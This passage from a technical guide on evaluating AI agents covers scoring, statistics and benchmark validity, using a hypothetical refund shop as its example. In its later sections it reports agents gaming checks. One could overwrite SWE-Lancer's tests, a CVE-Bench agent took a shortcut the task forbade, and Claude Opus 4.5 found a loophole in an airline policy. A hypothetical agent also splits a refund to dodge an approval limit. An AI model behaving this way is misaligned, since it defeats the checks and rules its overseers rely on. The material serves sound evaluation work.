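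Later work suggests that criteria written by newer models are still weak. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written criteria with human ones improved the accuracy of judgements by an average of 27%. In one example from *RubricBench* (2026), the task was impossible as stated, and the human criteria required a response to admit this. The model's criteria instead checked for items such as particular software libraries, and so accepted a response that people rejected. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured some of the general intent of human criteria but missed clinical detail.

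Eight of the nine practitioners who tried EvalGen were pleasantly surprised by how well its suggestions matched what they wanted, but their task was simple, and people recognise a good suggestion more easily than they notice a missing one. Models can also obscure a problem when they sort failures. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which users keep complaining about "lag" and a model files their comments under general performance issues, so the team misses a recurring complaint about slow responses.

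### Generating metrics automatically

Some tools go further and try to design the whole metric. *AutoLibra* (2025) groups people's open-ended comments on an agent's behaviour into metrics, each with examples of good and bad behaviour. *Litmus* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), built at the accounting firm PwC, derives metrics from an application's source code and a developer's answers to questions, without needing comments or labelled examples.

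Litmus first analyses which parts of the program depend on which others. A language model uses this analysis to map the main components and the ways each could fail, and a further check compares the map with the code. Litmus then matches each component with plausible types of metric. Where the code doesn't determine what counts as success, Litmus prompts the developer to decide, for example, whether an answer of "insufficient evidence" is a success or a failure. Each reply becomes a constraint that can allow, exclude or redefine a metric. For the refund agent, the developer might need to decide whether handing a customer to an employee is good, since the code shows only that the agent can do it.

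Gupta and colleagues tested Litmus on two auditing applications and one that answers scientific questions. They measured how closely its ranking of outputs matched the ranking from separate quality labels, where 1 means perfect agreement. On 58 scientific questions, Litmus reached 0.72, against 0.47 for the best alternative. Its leads on the auditing tasks were small enough to be due to chance (0.53 against 0.47, and 0.39 against 0.36), and the labels for those tasks came from a language model. Gupta and colleagues have not yet shown that the developer's answers make the metrics more valid, or that Litmus improves on metrics designed by hand.

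Starting from code is also risky because code records what developers built rather than what the shop intended. If a developer programmed the 30-day limit to run from the order date by mistake, a metric derived from that program could count wrong refusals as correct.

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo et al., 2026) tested whether AI coding assistants could write evaluations for 20 agents. Each agent came with a general request and a specific one, for 40 attempts in all. The study's metric, Eval@1, is the share of attempts in which the evaluation runs and produces meaningful results the first time. An evaluation fails if it gives every trial the same score, runs on invented data, or uses the agent's own answers as the correct ones.

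With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved an Eval@1 of 17.5%. EvalAgent, the researchers' own system, reached 65% by giving a coding assistant instructions, templates and current software documentation. This comparison somewhat overstates EvalAgent's advantage, because an ordinary assistant that read only the agents' source code reached 60%, though Zhou and colleagues say that evaluations run on stand-ins for real behaviour inflated that figure. Much of EvalAgent's success came from the documentation, without which its score fell to 20%. Newer models are now available and may make fewer programming errors.

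The evaluations that ran were often poor. Assistants that planned before coding produced an average of 12 metrics per agent, and assistants without EvalAgent's guidance tended to favour things that were easy to measure, such as response times. Under one plan, experts would rate answers from 1 to 5, but the code only looked for keywords. Another evaluation judged travel itineraries by searching for 30 action verbs, so the sentence "the museum was closed" scored as high as a detailed plan for a visit.

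The refund shop could create a metric like this without noticing. Suppose a script looks for forbidden refunds in a field called "refund_amount", but the database calls it "amount". The script would then report perfect compliance every time. The shop can catch such errors by running each metric on one trial it knows to be good and one it knows to be bad, since the scores should differ. A high Eval@1 also doesn't guarantee that a metric is relevant. A working measure of politeness would count as a success, but it wouldn't help the shop decide whether to let the agent pay refunds.

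### When experts cannot define good work in advance

Suppose the shop also asks a research agent to report on which supplier should make its next kettle. The shop's buyers can't list everything a good report should contain, because the most useful finding may be something they didn't know to ask about. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether research is comprehensive, and that a market survey and a review of a company before buying it need different standards.

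Experts may rate the same work differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The consistency of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. A person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change clearly exceeded the noise. Ratings rose by only 0.44 points on average, which could have been chance, so the inconsistency seems to come more from individuals than from a shared change in standards. But the weight the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable.

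If the buyers resemble those scientists, the shop can freeze the list of qualities it wants but should not treat one round of ratings as permanent. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a system to select ideas that matched the first round of ratings. The selected ideas seemed better in the second round, but the improvement disappeared once they corrected for changes in the repeated idea's ratings. The shop could make the same correction by having its buyers rescore one old report in every session.

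Failure analysis still helps, because people can often recognise bad work without being able to define good work. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) built a list of failures from research agents' records, much as the shop did from its transcripts, and used language models for part of the sorting. The buyers might find a price that isn't on the cited page, a missed safety recall, or no statement of which countries the report covers. Each of these can become a criterion. *DEER* (2025), a test of agents that write expert reports, found that unclear scope was a particularly common failure.

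Such criteria can be used to reject a bad report, but not to decide which of two sound reports is more useful. Making the criteria more detailed may not help. In *DEER*, breaking them into finer ones barely changed the correlation between automated and human scores (0.64, compared with 0.63 for a basic judge). Adding expert guidance raised it to 0.73. People may still have to make some of the judgements. Szymanski and colleagues saw participants deliberately leave a criterion broad to mark a point that needed discussion. One such criterion could be "Does the report raise anything that should change our choice of supplier?", which a buyer would answer for each report.

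## Turning runs into a score

Once the refund shop has frozen its criteria, it can run its agent and grade the trials. It still has to choose what the graders look at, how finely they grade, and how to combine their grades into one number. Any of these choices can change which of two agents looks better.

### Outcome, transcript or both

The simplest option is to grade only the outcome, as Yao and colleagues largely do in τ-bench. Code can check the outcome with little compute, and the agent can take any route to it. Li and colleagues removed tasks from Thinkingbox if their checks depended on the agent's sequence of tool calls.

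The drawback is that an agent can reach the right result by the wrong means. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this *corrupt success* in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, then had an LLM judge read the transcripts. The judge checked whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy and the customer's data accurately, whether it did what it said it did, and whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of the successes failed at least one check.

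Some of those failures were minor, since an unanswered question counted as much as a forbidden refund. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. But that review covered only trials the judge had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. The three models in the study have since been replaced by newer ones, which may behave better.

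Grading only the transcript is also risky because judges can accept false claims of success. Advani notes that these cases never overlap with corrupt success, which requires a correct outcome. The refund shop therefore needs to check both the outcome and the transcript, but it should grade only the transcript steps that its policy requires, such as the identity check.

### Pass or fail, grades and partial credit

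Pass-or-fail scoring suits yes-or-no decisions. "The agent handled 94% of requests correctly" is easy to understand, whereas an average of 4.1 out of 5 could describe an agent that is always fairly good or one that is usually excellent and occasionally terrible. But with pass-or-fail scoring, a slightly incomplete answer that fails gets the same score as a disastrous one.

A graded scale keeps that difference, but graders disagree more often. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, built a judge that scores answers from 0 to 5 by how well they cover an expert's teaching points. On 100 test answers, its score matched the expert's 55% of the time and was within one point 92% of the time. That may be good enough for comparing averages over many answers, but if the course accepted only answers that scored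 4 or more, a one-point disagreement could turn a pass into a fail.

Partial credit scores a run on a graded scale, based on the steps the agent completed. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several components, arguing that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is useful during development because it can show whether a change helped even when the agent still completes no tasks and its pass rate stays at 0%.

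Partial credit can make a measurement less noisy when few trials succeed. Because so few programs passed every unit test, an earlier programming benchmark discussed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported the share of tests each program passed. Chen and colleagues instead counted a program as correct only if it passed them all.

Steps are rarely equally important, however. Suppose the shop gives a quarter of the credit each for verifying the customer, getting confirmation, paying the refund and reporting the result truthfully. An agent that skips the identity check but does the rest earns 75%, though it may have paid a thief. An agent that verifies the customer, gets confirmation, finds that the payment tool is broken and says so also earns 75%. The shop can use partial credit to see where its agent gets stuck, but it shouldn't use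 it to decide whether to launch.

### Hard requirements and weighted averages

Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents. Agent A completes the customer's task in 90% of trials and follows the policy in 60%. Agent B completes the task in 75% and follows the policy in 85%. A weighted average multiplies each score by a number that represents its importance and adds the results:

| | Task success | Policy | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Equal weights |
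|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.81** | 0.75 |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 | **0.80** |

Agent A wins if task success has a weight above 0.625, and B wins if the weight is lower. More testing can't settle which weight is right, because that depends on what the shop cares about. The weights also determine how much of a gain in one measure makes up for a loss in the other. With weights of 0.7 for task success and 0.3 for policy compliance, a three-point gain in task success offsets a seven-point loss in compliance. The finance director might find those weights reasonable and still reject that trade if somebody put it to her directly.

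The alternative is a hard requirement, or gate, under which a trial passes only if the agent completes the task and follows the policy. The shop then doesn't have to choose any weights. The averages don't give the exact pass rates, which depend on how often the two kinds of failure coincide, but they are enough to show that Agent B does at least as well as Agent A. Agent A breaks the policy in 40% of trials, so it can't pass more than 60%. Agent B fails the task in 25% and breaks the policy in 15%, so it passes at least 60% even if the failures never coincide.

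Cao and colleagues found that a gate reversed the ranking of two models. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on task success, 0.68 to 0.61. When a trial also had to pass all six transcript checks, Kimi-K2-Thinking led, 0.27 to 0.16.

Gates treat every breach as equally serious, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. They also accumulate grading mistakes. If each of six checks wrongly fails 2% of good trials, and the mistakes are independent, the gate rejects about 11% of good trials. If a team adds a gate for every quality it values, its score may end up reflecting the judge's errors instead of the agent's performance.

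A policy breach should fail the trial outright when nothing else the agent did could make up for it and the grader can detect it accurately. Two examples are paying a refund without verifying the customer and paying more than $100 without an employee's approval. A script can check for the second. A curt reply shouldn't fail the trial, because a curt agent that pays the right person has still done most of its job.

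Qualities that are neither fatal nor trivial can have their own scores and minimums. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps its metrics separate and calls for setting minimum acceptable results before any runs begin. The shop could require an average politeness score of at least 4 out of 5, and because the scores are separate, politeness could not compensate for a missing identity check. However, separate scores may not produce a single winner.

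Even a plain pass rate is weighted, because the mix of tasks determines how much each kind of work counts. In the Thinkingbox results from Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have similar overall success rates, 66.5% and 65.4%. GPT-5.4 leads on travel bookings by 68% to 50%, while Opus 5 leads on IT and HR support for a consulting firm by 66% to 55%. If the suite had enough additional bookings, GPT-5.4 would lead overall. If half of the refund shop's tasks call for a refusal but only a tenth of its customers' requests do, its average gives refusals five times their real weight. The shop can correct this by scoring the two groups separately and weighting each by its share of live requests.

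### Two ways to score repeated trials

When a team runs each task several times, the average success rate is called pass@1, because it estimates the chance of success on a single attempt. Two other metrics describe what happens over *k* attempts:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds.
- **pass^k** (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* trials succeed.

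If an agent's chance of success on a task is *p* and its trials are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k* for that task. The score for a suite is the average over its tasks.

Chen and colleagues popularised pass@k in their work on Codex, an early code-writing model. Codex solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. They describe pass@k as letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of *k* answers. Pass@k suits tasks where answers can be checked before anyone uses them, as code can be with unit tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company wants the agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

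To see what the two metrics add to an average, compare agent C, which succeeds in 75% of trials on every task, with agent D, which always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest:

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Agent D | 75% | 75% | 75% |

For agent C, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or 42%, and the chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. For agent D, both figures are 75%, because repeating a task doesn't change the result. A team therefore has to compute the metrics for each task and then average them. Cubing agent D's overall 75% would wrongly give 42%.

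Which agent is better depends on what the shop can do about failures. If a script could spot a failed trial before any money moved, agent C could retry and would nearly always succeed, but the shop can't retry a refund it has already paid to the wrong person. Agent D's failures are easier to manage if they share a recognisable feature, such as orders with two items, because the shop can send those requests to an employee.

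However, pass^k doesn't measure how many of the shop's customers will have a bad experience. If every customer makes one request and the requests resemble the tasks, agents C and D each fail a quarter of the requests. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, regard pass@1 as a central measure of practical performance because users want the agent to succeed without a second request. The choice of *k* also greatly affects how alarming the result looks. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time on every task has a pass^20 of only 67%.

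The metrics are most informative together. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on pass@1 and by 30 points on pass^20 (47.5% against 17.6%), so Kimi-K3's successes are much less repeatable. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on such tasks. Its pass@1 rose clearly, but its pass@5 and pass@20 did not change by more than chance could explain. The training seems to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do, with little sign that it learned to do new ones.

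In practice nobody knows *p*, so a team has to estimate the metrics from a limited number of trials. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials at a task, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*, the standard estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose the refund agent passes the kettle task in three of four trials. There are four ways to choose three of those trials, and only one avoids the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%. Milletarì and Kundu show that cubing the observed pass rate, which would turn 75% into 42% here, overestimates pass^3 on average because it in effect counts some successful trials more than once. The estimate for a single task is still very rough, but the errors cancel out over many tasks.

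These formulas assume that one trial doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones. This is another reason to reset the shop's database between trials.

### How much of a score is luck

Suppose the agent passes 28 of 40 tasks, with one trial each. Its score is 70%, but another 40 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a different result. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for pass-or-fail scores, where *s* is the score and *m* the number of tasks:

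standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *m*) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.072

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, on either side of the measured success rate, so the agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks.

For the shop's earlier result of 188 passes in 200 trials, assuming 200 different tasks, the interval is about 91% to 97%. Even the top of that range is below the 98% threshold. The formula is unreliable when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes 40 of 40 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet an agent that fails 7% of the time would pass all 40 about once in 20 attempts.

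If the shop runs each of its 40 tasks five times and puts 200 into the formula, the interval shrinks to 6 points either way. Whether this is right depends on how the agent fails. If the agent has a 70% chance of passing each task, much as agent C has a 75% chance, each trial is as informative as a new task and the narrower interval is correct. If it always passes some tasks and never passes others, like agent D, the extra trials add no information, so the shop still has only 40 observations and the interval stays at 14 points either way.

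Real agents fall between these extremes. Repeated trials of one task share its difficulty, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of chance. Let *v* be the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and *q* the average variance between trials of the same task. With *m* tasks and *n* trials of each:

standard error = √((*v* + *q*/*n*) / *m*)

More trials shrink only the part with *q*, while more tasks shrink both parts. In a simulation with 20 tasks of widely varying difficulty and 20 trials per task, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 trials as independent gave 0.025, about a third of the correct value.

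A team can avoid the mistake by averaging each task's trials and then computing the standard error of the mean from the task averages. Li and colleagues used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws random samples of tasks from the results and measures how much the score varies. Whenever they drew a task, they kept all 20 of its trials together.

Related tasks cause the same problem. If the shop writes ten versions of the kettle task with different prices, an agent that misreads delivery dates may fail all ten. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster* and adjust the standard error for similar results within it. Miller applied this method to three public tests. On one that asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error was three times the naive figure. On another it barely changed, so the size of the correction depends on how alike the results in each cluster are.

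Extra trials are more useful when the shop cares only about its existing tasks. It can measure whether a change broke anything in the suite as precisely as it likes by running the suite more times. To predict performance on future requests, it needs more tasks that resemble those requests. An interval doesn't account for a badly chosen suite, the uncertainty an imperfect judge adds, or the inflation that comes from testing many versions and reporting the best.

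### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Most evaluations are comparisons, such as between the current agent and a version with new instructions. Suppose the shop runs both on the same 200 tasks. The current agent passes 140 (70%) and the new version passes 152 (76%). If the shop treats the two results as independent, the difference is 6 points with an interval of about 9 points either way, so the improvement could be luck.

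But both versions faced the same tasks, and most hard tasks are hard for both, so a *paired* comparison looks at the difference on each task. Say the versions agree on 180 tasks, the new one alone passes 16, and the old one alone passes 4. The difference is still 6 points, but the interval shrinks to about 4 points either way, which excludes zero. Pairing removes the noise that comes from how hard the chosen tasks happened to be for both versions. Miller calls this reduction in noise "free" because it requires no extra runs.

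Averaging several trials per task reduces noise further. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), adding it to pairing cut the noise to between a quarter and a half of its previous level. Lowering the model's temperature to get steadier results is a poor substitute, because it can change how well the agent performs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one coding agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero.

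Small improvements still take many questions or repeated runs to detect. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a paired test needs about 970 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. For a fixed suite of 500 software repairs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates that each agent needs about nine complete runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. With 40 tasks, the refund shop can detect a large improvement or a serious breakdown, but it shouldn't choose one prompt over another just because it scored 2 points higher.

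### Computing resources and other test conditions

Statistical formulas can't correct for a difference in how two tests were set up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks such as building software from source code. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

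Under strict enforcement, the system shut down a task's container (its isolated workspace) if it exceeded its resource allowance even for a moment. These infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of the trials. Tripling the allowance cut them to 2.1%, but the score hardly rose, because most of the trials this saved from shutdown would have failed anyway.

When the memory limit was more than three times the recommended amount, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could now use approaches that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard software packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit. Other models write the mathematical code themselves and need much less. The memory limit therefore partly determines whether the test favours agents that use little memory or agents that use whatever is available.

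The effect is smaller for less demanding work. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

The refund agent depends on other services, so if the order database responds slowly during one test, the agent may run out of time and appear worse than it was the week before. When the shop compares two versions, it should therefore change only the part under test and keep everything else the same, including the tasks, policy text, tools, simulated customer, judge, time limits and computing resources. Alternating runs of the two versions, rather than testing one on Monday and the other on Friday, also spreads any slow periods across both.

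The shop's report should give the exact versions and limits, the number of tasks, the number of trials per task, and the score with its interval. It should also state how the shop handled trials that broke for technical reasons. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* classifies each run as an infrastructure failure or a genuine one, using evidence such as exhausted credit or a crashed workspace, and leaves infrastructure failures out of the score. This is fair if the testing system crashed by itself, but it would hide a real fault if the agent caused the crash by requesting every order in the database at once. The shop should write the exclusion rule before it sees the results and report how many trials it excluded for each version.

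## Whether a pass means the task was done

More tasks and more trials make a score more precise, but they can't correct for faulty tasks or checks. A program that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, and more trials wouldn't change that score.

### Two conditions for a meaningful pass

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions that a test has to meet before its score reflects an agent's ability. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the testers want to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the check passes if and only if the agent completed the task. A test can break either condition in a way that makes scores too high or too low, as these faults in the refund shop's suite would:

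| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| **Task validity** | Every order that the agent should refuse has a number ending in R, so it never needs to read the policy. | The customer has bought two kettles, and the simulated customer's instructions don't say which one cracked. |
| **Outcome validity** | The script looks for a refund on the right order but ignores the amount. | The script looks for "64.00", but the database stores "64". |

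Published benchmarks have had all four kinds of fault. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. By replacing the tests with one that always passes, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In τ-bench's retail tasks, *SABER* (2025) found customers who ask to pay "with the credit card" when they have several on file, so even a capable agent may choose the wrong one.

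In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips, called kernels, and the benchmark compares each kernel's output with that of a correct program. Its checks varied the numbers in the input but never the input's shape or its layout in memory, so they passed kernels that would fail on other inputs. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, the checks could instead fail agents that had done the task. Many of them looked for particular elements on live web pages, and when the sites changed, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke.

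The do-nothing result is harder to classify. Some τ-bench customers ask for things the airline forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The check for these tasks confirms only that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing passes. If the task is just to leave the database alone, the agent has completed it without any ability, and the fault is in task validity. If the task is to check the ticket and turn the customer down, the agent has failed but passes anyway, and the fault is in outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues use the case to illustrate poor task validity but count it under outcome validity in their scoring. In both cases, the check has to test for something that only a capable agent would do.

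### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how benchmark makers report their results. They drew its items from 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. They then applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

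Missing one item is enough to put a benchmark on the list, so these counts don't show how wrong the scores were. MLE-bench, for example, is among the seven with task-validity problems only because its instructions omit the versions of tools such as Python. Measured effects on scores are more informative. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the do-nothing agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out. The do-nothing agent scored only 6% on the retail tasks, where few requests call for a refusal. OSWorld's broken tasks lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points.

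KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels from one AI system by 31 percentage points. Researchers measured this by having a language model write extra test cases, verifying them by hand, and running them on kernels the system had produced earlier. The error could be larger or smaller for other systems.

The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, and cut its overestimate of performance by 33 points. The larger fault, which inflated scores by 32.5 points, was in the check for an attack where the agent adds a SLEEP command to a database query and learns about the data from how long the reply takes. The check searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass without making the command run.

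The other fault affected three tasks in which the agent had to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post on the blog ddkang, explains that the researchers became suspicious when a fairly weak agent kept passing one of the harder tasks. The agent was contacting the server directly instead of through the website. After the researchers blocked this route, success rates fell by up to 10 points.

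A checklist can still miss serious faults. τ-bench got full marks for task validity, partly because its makers had verified the answers by hand. But *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's HAL website, now reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys. The checklist item recorded that somebody had verified the answers, which is weaker evidence than running a known correct solution and seeing it pass.

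### What the benchmarks' makers have repaired

CVE-Bench 2.0 includes both repairs. τ-bench now has several versions. The 2024 version is still online with a notice that its tasks are out of date, according to Future AGI's *Tau-bench explained*. In 2026 Sierra, the company behind the original benchmark by Yao and colleagues, released τ³-bench with more than 75 task fixes, many prompted by outside audits. The fixes removed wrong expected actions, clarified instructions and corrected tasks that no agent could complete. Sierra's announcement doesn't include a do-nothing score for the repaired tasks, so it's unclear how much of the original 38% remains. Princeton offers a smaller alternative, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the 26 tasks without known problems.

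KernelBench is only partly repaired. It now has randomised testing and better problem sizes, but Martínez (2026) notes that new ways to cheat appear even after the known ones are blocked. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, reports that KernelBench and two similar benchmarks still test each kernel on inputs of a single shape, which was one of the gaps behind the 31-point error.

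### Testing the refund metric before the agent

The refund shop can find many such faults by running fake agents whose correct scores it already knows. Suppose its suite has 40 tasks, and the agent should pay a refund in 20 and refuse in the other 20. The simplest fake agent never replies and never calls a tool. It should score zero, but under the shop's four criteria it scores 50% because it passes every refusal task. On those tasks it pays nothing, as criterion 1 requires. Criteria 2 and 3 apply only when the agent pays. It satisfies criterion 4 because it makes no statement that could contradict the database.

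To fix this, the shop can require the agent to look up the order and tell the customer which rule prevents the refund. It should then try a fake agent that looks up every order and always says the 30 days have passed. That agent will still pass the refusal tasks where the date is the reason, but it will fail all 20 refund tasks. This is another reason to score the two groups separately. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of such trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, only GAIA, a test for general assistants, had done anything similar, by reporting the results of a search engine.

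Another useful fake agent lists every possible answer. τ-bench checks some replies by searching for a required piece of text, so an agent that printed the whole database scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, slightly more than the agent that did nothing. If a customer asks how many days remain to return a toaster, and the script searches the reply for "21", an agent that prints every number from 1 to 30 will pass. The shop's check should accept only one answer and fail any reply that reveals other customers' data.

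Running a known correct solution tests for the opposite mistake, failing a task that was done. For each task, a script can make the right tool calls and send prepared messages, or an employee can play the agent with the same tools. Every grader should pass the result. If one doesn't, either the task is impossible or the grader is wrong.

Graders that pass one correct solution may still fail others. One task in BIRD, a benchmark for database queries, is to return details of the country with the smallest population. One reasonable query returns every country tied for smallest, and another returns just one of them. BIRD compares results with those of its own stored query, so it can fail a reasonable answer. The shop should test its graders on a second valid route, such as one where the agent states the refund amount before it verifies the customer's identity. It can also make copies of the correct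 solution with one error in each, such as a refund of $46 or an extra refund on another order. Each copy should fail on the criterion it breaks.

### Reading passes and unsolved tasks

False passes will stay hidden unless someone reads successful transcripts as well as the failed ones developers need to fix the agent. In one software-repair task from SWE-bench, a plotting library mishandled missing values in two lists of data. An AI system's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch was wrong, but it passed because the tests used only data with missing values at the same places in both lists. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis that found incorrect passing patches for about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version whose tasks people had checked by hand.

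If 5% of the refund agent's passes are false, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one. The shop can also look for implausible passes. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* suggests comparing a kernel's speed with the chip's theoretical limit, since a kernel that beats the limit must be skipping some of the computation. For the refund agent, an implausible pass would be a completed refund with no call to the payment tool, perhaps left over from an earlier trial.

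Tasks that no agent ever passes may also be broken. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Terminal-Bench (2026) provides some evidence. Its team repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May, including one whose instructions specified one database language while its tests required another. Agents have now solved several tasks that none had solved before, and no task remains unsolved.

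The shop shouldn't delete every task its agent fails, because that would raise the score without improving the agent. An employee should first attempt the task with the same tools and information. If the employee's solution passes, the task is fair and the agent needs work.

### When an agent finds a loophole

The makers of a test can't anticipate everything an agent might do. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, found a loophole in τ²-bench's airline policy. The policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the correct response in the answer key was to refuse. But under the same policy, basic economy customers can upgrade to a better cabin, and bookings in the better cabins can be changed to other flights. Opus 4.5 worked out that the customer could upgrade first and then change the flight. On other occasions it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted.

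Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as gaming the rules. The model's system card is more critical and describes the result as "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent".

There is a good case for failing the agent. Airlines sell basic economy cheaply because it is inflexible, and a manager might object if an employee routinely helped customers get around the restriction. The objection is stronger if the agent moves the customer back to basic economy after changing the flight, as Opus 4.5 sometimes considered. But the written policy allows each step, and the agent had no other way to know what the airline wanted. One of τ-bench's worked examples even has the agent refuse to change a basic economy flight and offer to cancel and rebook it instead.

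Neither verdict should count until someone fixes the task. Two experts could disagree about what this policy means, so a fail shows only that the agent interpreted it differently from the person who wrote the answer key. The policy's owner has to decide whether the upgrade route is acceptable, put that in writing and run the task again. When Anthropic added a sentence saying that the policy aimed to prevent any route to a modification, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes.

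Faults like this can also hide differences between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On Anthropic's corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also covered problems other than the loopholes, and Anthropic had an interest in a higher score, although it submitted its fixes to the benchmark's maintainers. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

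An agent can satisfy the customer and follow the letter of the rules and still deserve to fail. Suppose a customer is owed $180 for a coffee machine, and the refund agent avoids the approval rule by making two payments of $90. Each payment is below the $100 limit, but the rule is plainly meant to limit how much the agent can pay on its own, and any two managers would call this a breach. The shop should fail the trial and rewrite the rule to cover the total paid on an order, so that the agent sees the same rule the grader enforces.

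### Simulated customers and real ones

If a simulated customer doesn't behave like a real one, the result can be misleading even when the task and the check are sound. A good agent can fail because the customer gives the wrong order number, and a customer who volunteers every detail can help a poor agent pass. When Anthropic ran τ²-bench, it gave the simulated telecom customers extra instructions because they sometimes ended conversations incorrectly.

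In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of trials when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Success rates with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer fell in between. Scores with each of the two Claude models varied by more than 3 points between runs, so chance may explain part of the 8.9-point gap. The benchmark may also have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data.

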